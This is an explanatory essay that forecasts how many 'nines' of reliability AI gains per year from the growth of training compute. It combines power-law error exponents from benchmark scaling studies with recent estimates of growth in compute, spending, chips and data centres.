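# Projecting nines of AI reliability per year from the growth of training compute

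## What a nine of reliability is, and why compute is used to forecast it

Engineers often count a system's reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds at 90% of its attempts has one nine, a system that succeeds at 99% has two, and each further nine means that failures are ten times rarer. The reliability of artificial intelligence (AI) can be counted the same way and forecast from the computation used in training. AI models tend to make fewer mistakes when they are trained with more computation, and over wide ranges the mistakes seem to shrink by roughly the same proportion each time the computation grows by the same multiple. If that pattern holds, the yearly growth of computation determines how many nines AI gains each year.

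### Error rates and nines

The error rate of a system is the share of its attempts at a stated kind of task that fail. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so an error rate of 0.01 (10⁻²) gives two nines. The definition covers the values in between as well: a 95% success rate comes to 1.3 nines, 99.5% comes to 2.3, and a system that fails half the time has 0.3 of a nine. For a system that does 1,000 tasks a day, the first five nines look like this:

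| Nines | Success rate | Error rate | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 100 a day |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

Going from one nine to two raises the success rate by nine percentage points, while going from four to five raises it by 0.009 of a point. Either step leaves whoever has to clean up after the system with 90% fewer failures to handle.

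Operators of large online services have long used this scale, traditionally for uptime, the share of the year in which a service is running. *Embracing Risk*, a Google chapter on managing service reliability, explains that Google instead measures the share of requests that succeed, because a service spread across the world is nearly always up somewhere and uptime therefore carries little information. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can return up to 250 errors that day and still meet a 99.99% target. The same definition fits an AI system if tasks replace requests.

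A count of nines means little unless the task is specified. The same model might have three nines at copying a date from an invoice and less than one at a week's worth of programming. The count also gives every failure the same weight, although, as Google notes, a failed sign-up by a new user is worse than a failed background check for email. Failures can differ much more in severity for AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions itself, such as editing files or placing orders). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. The paper therefore uses "reliability" only for how an agent fails, which covers whether it behaves consistently, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the damage. It uses "accuracy"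 for how often an agent fails, so a forecast of nines is a forecast of accuracy in the paper's terms.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which Our World in Data equates with a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the usual convention of counting only the operations used to train the final version of a system. This excludes earlier experiments and the computation later used to answer users' questions.

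Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Outsiders rely heavily on its compute figures because developers often publish none. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, describes two main methods, one of which calculates compute from the hardware and the training time. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the maximum. At 30%, 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each gives about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

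The other method counts operations from the model's design. For a language model, compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The factor is six because, for each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, then in about four more operations to calculate the correction.

Numbers this large are easier to compare by ratio than by difference. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, estimates 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4 (2023), an increase of about 67 times, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. With a growth factor of 5, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so it is 5 times larger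 after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three.

### Power laws

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one of them by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. For errors and compute the relation is

error rate = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant that sets the starting level, and α is the error exponent, which sets how quickly errors fall.

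Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP fails at 10% of its tasks. Raising a number to the power 0.5 means taking its square root, so multiplying the compute by 100 divides the failure rate by 10, which adds one nine. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then fails at 1% of its tasks, and a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP fails at 0.1%.

Multiplying compute by any factor k divides the error rate by k^α, whether that rate started at 10% or 0.01%. Equal multiplications of compute therefore add equal numbers of nines, and α is also the number of nines that a tenfold increase adds (here, half a nine). The graph of error rate against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

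Each nine requires multiplying compute by the same factor, but the amount of compute added grows with each one. In the example, the second nine takes an extra 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the third an extra 9.9 × 10²⁷, a hundred times as much.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes a floor in the general law, a level that the measured quantity approaches but never goes below, however much compute the developer adds. Only the part above the floor follows the straight line. If the answer key is wrong for 0.5% of a test's questions, a flawless model will score 99.5%, and its measured reliability will stop at 2.3 nines. The same work treats the power law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings.

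### Why forecasters use compute as the clock

Forecasters would like to track what makes models better rather than the passage of time. Compute has three advantages over other possible causes, such as the quality of research ideas or of training data: outsiders can measure it, it has grown steadily, and performance has improved as it grew.

Estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates an error margin of a factor of 3 either way, the next grade a factor of 10, and those it labels speculative a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is in the speculative group because it rests on second-hand reporting. With the invented exponent of 0.5, an error of a factor of 31 shifts the predicted reliability by three quarters of a nine, so the compute estimate for a single model is a poor basis for predicting its reliability. These errors affect a trend across many models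 less, since some estimates will be too high and others too low.

Training compute has grown steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Few inputs to any technology have grown this fast for this long at a roughly constant rate.

The evidence that performance follows compute goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no flattening at the upper end, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

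Users care about task success rather than loss, however, and a small drop in loss could come with a large change in task success or with none. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured task success directly. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks ranging from science questions to programming. The negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power law in training FLOP. When accuracy is high, this is almost the same as a power law in the error rate. At 99% accuracy, for example, the negative natural logarithm of accuracy is 0.01005 and the error rate is 0.01. They then fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error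 of about two percentage points.

This is the most direct support for a forecast in nines, but it has limits. The largest of those runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 10,000 times as much. A miss of two percentage points is minor for a model that scores 60%, but it is twice the error rate of a model that scores 99%. The experiments support the shape of the curve at low and middling success rates, and extending it through the third and fourth nine is an extrapolation.

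Forecasters still use compute. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to larger scale and called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, and the paper describes this trend as arguably driven by the exponential growth of compute over the same years.

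How much of the improvement came from compute is arguable, because researchers also improved their algorithms during those years, and part of compute's apparent effect may be due to other inputs that grew alongside it. This hardly matters to a forecaster while all the inputs grow together, but it matters a great deal once compute slows, because the other inputs may either keep growing or slow down with it.

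### Equal work and equal time

The idea that each nine takes a similar amount of work originated outside scaling laws. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called that work a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", which would be 0.4 to 0.6 nines a year. He also recalled a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and said that self-driving was still nowhere near done more than a decade later. He expects production software to follow the same pattern, because a single mistake there can also have very serious consequences.

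This is one engineer's recollection, and no published error rates support it. Karpathy was talking about the engineering labour of finding the situations in which the car fails and fixing them, not about compute.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar view through measurement in *New Paper*, a 2026 post introducing their study of agents. They judge that an agent working autonomously in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before its unreliability stops being an issue. For the system in the table, that means between one failure a day and one every hundred days. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. Some older fields have stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues note that the strictest grade of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, and that American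 aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Those targets cover only dangerous failures, and the aviation target is set per flight hour, so they do not translate directly into nines per task.

Rabanser and colleagues also expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on for each further nine. They give this as a reason to distrust a straight-line projection of their own reliability scores, which would have agents reaching 100% within three years. They acknowledge that it remains to be seen whether this expectation holds.

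Google gives a less encouraging rule of thumb from running its own services: one step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before. Whether this contradicts Karpathy depends largely on how work is measured. In the invented power law, each nine takes a hundred times as much compute as the last, so the work per nine is constant if measured in hundredfold increases in compute, but grows a hundredfold with each nine if measured in operations.

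The difference determines how long each nine takes. If each nine took a fixed number of engineer-years, as in Karpathy's account, a team of constant size would gain them at a steady pace. Under a power law in compute, each nine takes the same time only if compute grows at a constant exponential rate. In the invented model, which has one nine at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer that multiplies compute by ten every year gains a nine every two years for as long as that growth lasts. If the developer instead adds a constant 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each year, which is the same increase in the first year, the second nine takes 11 years and the third another 1,100.

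Developers have so far kept training compute growing exponentially. How many nines of reliability does AI gain per year at that rate, and how many would it still gain if compute grew more slowly?

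## The formula for nines per year and the exponents that go into it

Converting compute growth into nines takes some algebra and one measured number, the error exponent α. The algebra is valid as long as the power law holds, but the exponent is much less certain, because researchers have measured it only on small models that still fail often, and it varies by a factor of three across benchmarks.

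### From compute growth to nines per year

Taking minus the base-10 logarithm of both sides of the power law, error rate = A × C^(−α), gives

nines = α × log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(A)

The last term is a constant, so it cancels out of any comparison between two dates. If compute grows from C₁ to C₂ between those dates, the gain in nines is α × log₁₀(C₂/C₁). Over a single year the ratio C₂/C₁ is the growth factor g, so

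nines per year = α × log₁₀(g)

The number of years per nine is one divided by this figure. Gaining one nine requires multiplying compute by 10^(1/α).

With α = 0.25, for example, each additional nine takes 10⁴ = 10,000 times as much compute. If compute grows 5x a year, roughly the recent rate for frontier language models, reliability improves by 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.17 nines a year and each nine takes 5.7 years. At that rate, a failure rate of one task in ten in late 2026 would fall to one in a hundred by the middle of 2032. The table gives nines per year for three exponents and three growth factors, with years per nine in brackets.

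| Error exponent α | Compute multiple per nine | 2x a year | 3x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 215 million | 0.036 (28) | 0.057 (17) | 0.084 (12) |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.075 (13) | 0.119 (8.4) | 0.175 (5.7) |
| 0.45 | about 170 | 0.135 (7.4) | 0.215 (4.7) | 0.315 (3.2) |

The formula uses the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so halving that factor always subtracts the same amount from the pace of nines: log₁₀(2) × α, or about 0.30 × α nines a year. This is 43% of the pace if compute was growing 5x a year, 50% at 4x, 63% at 3x and 100% at 2x, because compute then stops growing. To halve the pace from 5x, growth would have to fall to the square root of 5, about 2.2x a year.

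Doubling times are easier to reason with because the number of nines gained per year is inversely proportional to the doubling time of compute. If compute grows 5x a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. If the doubling time rises to 10.3 months, the number of nines gained per year halves.

These comparisons don't depend on the exponent, as long as it stays constant as compute grows. Slowing growth from 5x to 2.5x reduces the pace by 43% whether α is 0.12 or 0.45. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the relative effect of a slowdown than about the number of nines per year. The exponent affects the absolute pace more than the growth rate does. Going from the lowest α in the table to the highest multiplies the pace by 3.75, while going from 2x growth to 5x multiplies it by 2.3.

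### Loss exponents are not task exponents

Most published scaling laws describe loss rather than task success. Putting their exponents straight into the formula would be convenient and wrong.

Loss is an average over every token in a text, including the many that no task depends on. It also has a floor well above zero, because several different words could reasonably come next in most sentences, and more compute can't remove that uncertainty. The error rate on a well-posed task has no such floor, so Krajewski and colleagues leave a floor term out of their main law.

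A task's error rate can have a different exponent from the loss even if the two are tightly related. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls with compute as C^(−λ), and the task's error rate is proportional to the κ-th power of that excess loss. The error rate then falls as C^(−κλ), so its exponent is κ times the loss exponent. For illustration, if λ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would add 0.1 nines on a task with κ = 2 and 0.25 nines on a task with κ = 5.

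*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a relation of this kind on maths problems, using the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution in place of the loss. The conversion factor κ rose with the number of attempts allowed at each problem, so it is not fixed even for a single benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted a loss-like quantity from compute, then predicted accuracy from that quantity, and tested the result on larger models that they had left out of the fit. Their predictions were off by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 percentage points, depending on the curve they used for the second step. A power law fitted directly to accuracy was off by 1.5 points in the same comparison. They attribute the gap to errors in the first step, which the second step amplifies.

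*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It too fits one law to test loss and a separate one, with its own exponent and floor, to the error rate on downstream tasks. The loss exponents run from 0.22 to 0.27. They are close to the middle value of α in the table above but don't support it, because they describe loss and cover only the compute spent on fine-tuning. Fitting to only a few training runs can also leave an exponent very uncertain. For one of the models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.48.

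### Exponents from twelve benchmarks

The best available source for α is the study by Krajewski and colleagues. For each of their twelve benchmarks they fitted

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

For an error rate of ε, accuracy is 1 − ε, and the left-hand side expands to

−ln(1 − ε) = ε + ε²/2 + ε³/3 + …

With only the first term, this would be a pure power law in the error rate, and the other terms add little when errors are rare. At an error rate of 10%, the left-hand side is 0.105, which is 5% higher than the error rate itself. At an error rate of 50%, it is 0.69, nearly 40% higher.

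The formula for nines therefore underestimates the compute needed to improve an unreliable model. With α = 0.25, it implies that going from 50% success to 90% takes 625 times the compute, while the fitted law implies about 1,900 times. The gap shrinks quickly as reliability rises. The formula implies 10,000 times the compute for each of the next two nines, while the fitted law implies about 12,000 times to go from 90% to 99% and about 10,200 times to go from 99% to 99.9%.

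A model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, so Krajewski and colleagues rescale accuracy on multiple-choice tests to make guessing count as zero. This multiplies every error rate on a given test by the same constant, which changes A but not α once errors are rare.

The paper's fitted coefficients appear in an appendix, but the column headings can't be taken literally. The column headed "alpha" runs from 7 to 19, and an exponent of 7 would mean that doubling compute cut −ln(accuracy) by a factor of more than 100. The numbers make sense if the first column holds e^(−α) and the second holds the natural logarithm of A. On that reading, the curve for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, passes through about 60% accuracy at 3 × 10²² FLOP. This is close to the average accuracy of about 58% implied by the errors the paper reports for its larger models.

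A second law in the same paper provides another check. It gives model size and the amount of training data separate exponents, a and b. If a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the combined exponent is ab/(a + b), which is within about 0.02 of the values below on all twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | α | Years per nine at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQS | Answer factual questions from web searches | 0.13 | 11 |
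| LBPP | Write harder Python programs | 0.14 | 10 |
| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do a physical task | 0.15 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | 0.18 | 8.2 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 0.18 | 7.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 0.18 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 0.19 | 7.7 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 0.21 | 6.9 |
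| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 0.23 | 6.3 |
| SciQ | Answer science exam questions | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likely continuation of a text | 0.29 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | 0.37 | 3.8 |

The median exponent is 0.185 and the mean is 0.21. At the median, each additional nine takes about 250,000 times as much compute, or 7.7 years of growth at 5x per year.

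When extended, the fitted curve for GSM8K reaches its first nine (90%) at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers passed years ago. The HumanEval curve reaches 90% only at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the compute of Grok 4. Neither figure predicts when a commercial product will reach 90%, because the law covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train their models further on instructions and worked solutions, and Krajewski and colleagues caution that this can change accuracy.

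GSM8K has the highest exponent in the table, but that exponent is also the least trustworthy. The method's average error on larger models ranged from half a point on SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

The exponent for a task also depends on the training data. Most of the experiments used a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the power law still described eight of the benchmarks well, but the models stayed at chance level on maths and code, gaining no nines from extra compute. A developer who chooses data to suit a task can probably get a better exponent on it than one who does not.

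### One attempt or many

Ten of the twelve benchmarks ask for a short answer, and a single attempt at each question decides the score. But AI agents produce long outputs, and a user can often let them try again. Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts with Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They had the models attempt each of 128 GSM8K problems many times and recorded the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For each k, they fitted a power law in compute with a floor.

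With one attempt per problem, the compute exponent was 0.121. It rose steadily with the number of attempts, reaching 0.375 at 10,000 attempts, though a caption in the same paper gives a narrower range for the exponent, from about 0.15 to 0.3. Krajewski and colleagues saw a similar interaction on their two programming benchmarks, where extra attempts helped more for models trained with more compute.

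The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a system that works unattended. Getting one right answer in ten thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. Programmers with good tests and mathematicians whose proofs a computer can verify have such a checker, so the steeper exponent may apply to them, though they have to run the model thousands of times. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight or answer a customer has no such checker and has to rely on the agent's first answer.

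For single attempts at GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues get an exponent of 0.12, while Krajewski and colleagues get 0.37 at similar amounts of compute. Training data probably explain a good part of the gap, because Krajewski and colleagues deliberately included mathematical reasoning, while Pythia was trained on a general-purpose collection of text. Schaeffer and colleagues also sampled each answer at random from the model's probabilities, which is a harsher test than taking its most likely answer. The floor in the Pythia fit does not explain the gap, since allowing for a floor normally makes the fitted exponent larger. At 5x growth, each nine takes 3.8 years with the exponent of 0.37 and 12 years with 0.12.

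### Whether the exponent shrinks at larger scale

A power law yields a steady pace only if α stays the same as compute grows. Some recent work on loss gives reason to doubt that. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted their loss with two power-law terms above a floor:

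loss = a + b × C^(−c) + e × C^(−f)

In a sum like this, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the curve's effective exponent slowly approaches the smaller one as compute grows. With invented exponents of 0.2 and 0.05, for example, the excess loss falls with an effective exponent of 0.125 at the compute where the two terms are equal. The effective exponent is 0.17 with 10,000 times less compute and 0.08 with 10,000 times more. A researcher who had only the small models would see a nearly straight line and would overestimate every later gain.

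These exponents are for loss, so they don't directly measure gains in nines. The same mechanism could easily affect task errors, though. A benchmark's error rate is an average over questions, and extra compute reduces errors faster on some questions than on others. As the easy questions are solved, a growing share of the remaining errors comes from the questions where compute helps least, and the exponent of the average drifts towards theirs. This would matter most in the third and fourth nine, where only those errors are left.

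We can't tell from the benchmark data whether the plain power law or a curve with a bend is right. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both and compared how well each predicted the performance of their larger models. The plain law had the smaller average error, 2.0 points against 2.5, but each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The predictions extended over only a factor of 6.7 in compute, and a slow bend would barely show over that range.

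Better methods can also raise the exponent. Ferbach and colleagues mainly set out to develop a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A standard optimiser needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as theirs to reach the same loss, and the new optimiser's advantage grew with model size. A fixed 1.4-fold reduction in compute would raise reliability once, by about 0.04 of a nine at α = 0.25, whereas an advantage that keeps growing with scale makes the curve steeper. Their largest run used only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it is unknown whether the advantage would keep growing up to frontier scale.

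### Errors that compute does not remove

A floor under the error rate, or irreducible error, adds a constant to the power law:

error rate = A × C^(−α) + E

If E is 3%, no model can score above 97%, and measured reliability cannot exceed −log₁₀(0.03) = 1.52 nines. It starts to understate progress long before it reaches that limit. The table shows measured reliability on a test with 3% irreducible error as the other errors shrink.

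| Errors that compute can remove | Nines without the floor | Measured error rate | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 13% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 2 | 4% | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.1% | 1.51 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 3.01% | 1.52 |

With α = 0.25, each row takes 10,000 times as much compute as the one before. From the second row to the third, reliability really improves by one nine, but the test shows only one-ninth of that gain. Anyone who estimated α from the last three rows would conclude that more compute had almost stopped improving reliability.

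A wrong answer key makes the model look less reliable than it is, and correcting the test would fix this. When a question has two defensible readings, though, choosing the unintended one is still a failure, because users also write ambiguous requests and need the system to work out what they meant.

The error floor is hard to estimate while models are still far from it. In a variant of their law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the maximum achievable accuracy, or ceiling, for each benchmark. It was 100% for seven benchmarks, but 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA, which would cap those three between 1.0 and 1.3 nines. For WebQS it was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be correct, but using it cut the average forecast error on larger models from 1.7 points to 0.3. A ceiling can evidently improve a short-range forecast just by letting the curve flatten, so a good fit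 does not show that the ceiling is real.

The Pythia results are a stronger warning against treating a fitted floor as a limit for all models. For single attempts at GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a floor of about 2 in −ln(accuracy), which means that the success rate could never exceed e⁻², or about 14%. The curve fitted by Krajewski and colleagues gives 56% on the same benchmark at the compute of the largest Pythia model. The floor applied to Pythia and its training data, and other models did better. It also disappeared from the Pythia fits once the models had about a hundred attempts at each problem, so they could produce the right answers, but only rarely on a single attempt.

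### A low, a middle and a high exponent

Using any of these exponents at three nines is a long extrapolation. The highest accuracy in the benchmark study is on SciQ, where the fitted curve reaches about 95%, or 1.3 nines, at the largest training run. Reaching three nines from there at α = 0.25 would take roughly six million times as much compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their forecasts became dependable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, which at α = 0.25 is a gap of about half a nine.

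With that caution, 0.12 is a sensible low value. It matches the single-attempt exponent for Pythia and is just below the lowest exponent among the twelve benchmarks. An exponent that shrinks with scale could still fall below 0.12, so it is not a lower bound.

The middle value, 0.25, is a slightly generous judgement. Nine of the twelve benchmarks fall below it, and at their median of 0.185, with training compute growing 5x per year, a nine would take two years longer than at 0.25. The argument for a higher value is that frontier developers choose their data and training methods to suit the tasks they sell. Krajewski and colleagues did this to some extent for mathematics and got an exponent of 0.37.

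The high value of 0.45 comes from the growth of time horizons, which implies an exponent of about that size if we attribute all the progress to compute. The single-attempt and repeated-attempt fits all give lower exponents. The benchmark experiments kept the training recipe fixed while compute grew, so their exponents isolate the effect of compute. Time horizons grew while developers were improving everything at once, so 0.45 is best read as the exponent for compute together with whatever usually grows alongside it.

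## How fast training compute is growing

The growth factor g in the formula for nines per year is the growth in the number of operations used to train the best models. Forecasters and journalists may use "compute growth" to mean this, or to mean growth in developers' spending, in the capacity of chips sold, or in the size of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these grow at quite different rates. The last column of the table gives the nines per year at the middle exponent, α = 0.25, if training compute grew at the rate in each row.

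| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Nines per year at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training runs | 5x | since 2020 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 2023 to late 2026 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 0.15 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | estimate of November 2026 | 0.12 |
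| World stock of AI chips, by capacity | 3x | 2025 | 0.12 |
| Capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5x | since 2024 | 0.10 |

The growth rate in the first row is the right one for the formula, because researchers measured α by comparing a model's error rate with the number of operations used to train that model. Using the growth of chip sales instead would give a forecast of 43% fewer nines per year.

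### The largest training runs

Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows 4x to 6x a year (90% interval), which at α = 0.25 means 0.15 to 0.19 nines a year. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty in the exponent.

Older samples and samples selected in other ways show similar growth rates. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4x to 5x a year among notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. In a longer series starting in 2010, it found growth of 4.4x a year, mostly because developers spent more. Costs are also consistent with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and that since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought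 about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2x a year.

The 5x trend is unconfirmed for the latest generation of models. The largest training run of known size is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are limited after early 2025. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

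A slowdown since then could easily go unnoticed in the long-run average. If training compute grew 5x a year for the five years up to mid-2025 and only 2x a year for the next 16 months, the average over the whole period would be about 4.1x a year, which is still inside the 90% interval.

If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimates that in late March 2026 the largest data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity equivalent to about 690,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, the whole site would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or about twice as much with 8-bit numbers. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ was therefore possible, but it would have occupied the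 largest site in the world for months, or several sites at once, so it is quite plausible that nobody did one.

Whether training compute has grown 5x or 2x per year since mid-2025 makes only a modest difference to projected reliability so far. At 5x, compute would now be 3.4 times as large as at 2x, which adds 0.13 of a nine at α = 0.25. The gap would grow by another 0.1 of a nine each year.

### Spending, chips and data centres

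No training compute figures are available for the newest models, so the next best evidence is how fast the inputs to training are growing. Of these inputs, spending has the most recent data. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

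Computing power should grow faster than spending because chips improve. If each dollar buys 30% more every year, roughly the long-run rate, Anthropic's compute grows 5.2x and OpenAI's 3.9x. At the recent rate of 49%, the figures are 6x and 4.5x. But both developers rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute. The totals also include the compute used to serve customers.

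OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total speed. The results are 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million, an increase of about 17x in two years. Power tripled each year, and the rest of the growth came from better chips.

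Growth across the industry is slower. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

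After a surge in sales, the stock of chips in use can grow faster than sales for a while. The stock tripled in 2025, and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI put its growth at 3.3x a year since 2022. If sales continue to grow 2.5x a year and few chips retire, the stock will grow about 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, and its growth will then settle towards 2.5x a year. By one index in Epoch AI's data, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6x, but the additional growth came from faster serving, which does not increase training compute.

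Data centres matter because a training run is easiest to manage on one site. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten record-holding sites and estimated the capacity of most of them from satellite images, permits and company statements. Varying the data at random within plausible errors gave growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The record for a site's electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

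An older dataset gives a slower rate for computing capacity too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year. Growth also comes in jumps. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) holds the current record with its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site before late 2027.

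### How training runs outgrow the supply of chips

If the chip stock triples each year, a training run can still grow fivefold, because its size depends on more than the number of chips in the world:

training compute = world chip capacity × share of it used for the run × length of the run × speed gained from lower precision

The last term also includes changes in how busy the developer keeps the chips. The growth factors of the four terms multiply. With chip capacity growing 3x a year, the other three terms must together contribute a factor of 1.67 a year for training compute to grow 5x. Each of those three adds to growth only while it is rising.

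Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. A developer that trains for six months instead of three doubles the operations on the same chips, but has to train for a year to double them again. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to this. These two estimates are not quite consistent. On the logarithmic scale that matters for nines, 1.4x is only about a fifth of the 5x annual growth in compute, and runs would have to get 1.7x longer each year to account for a third.

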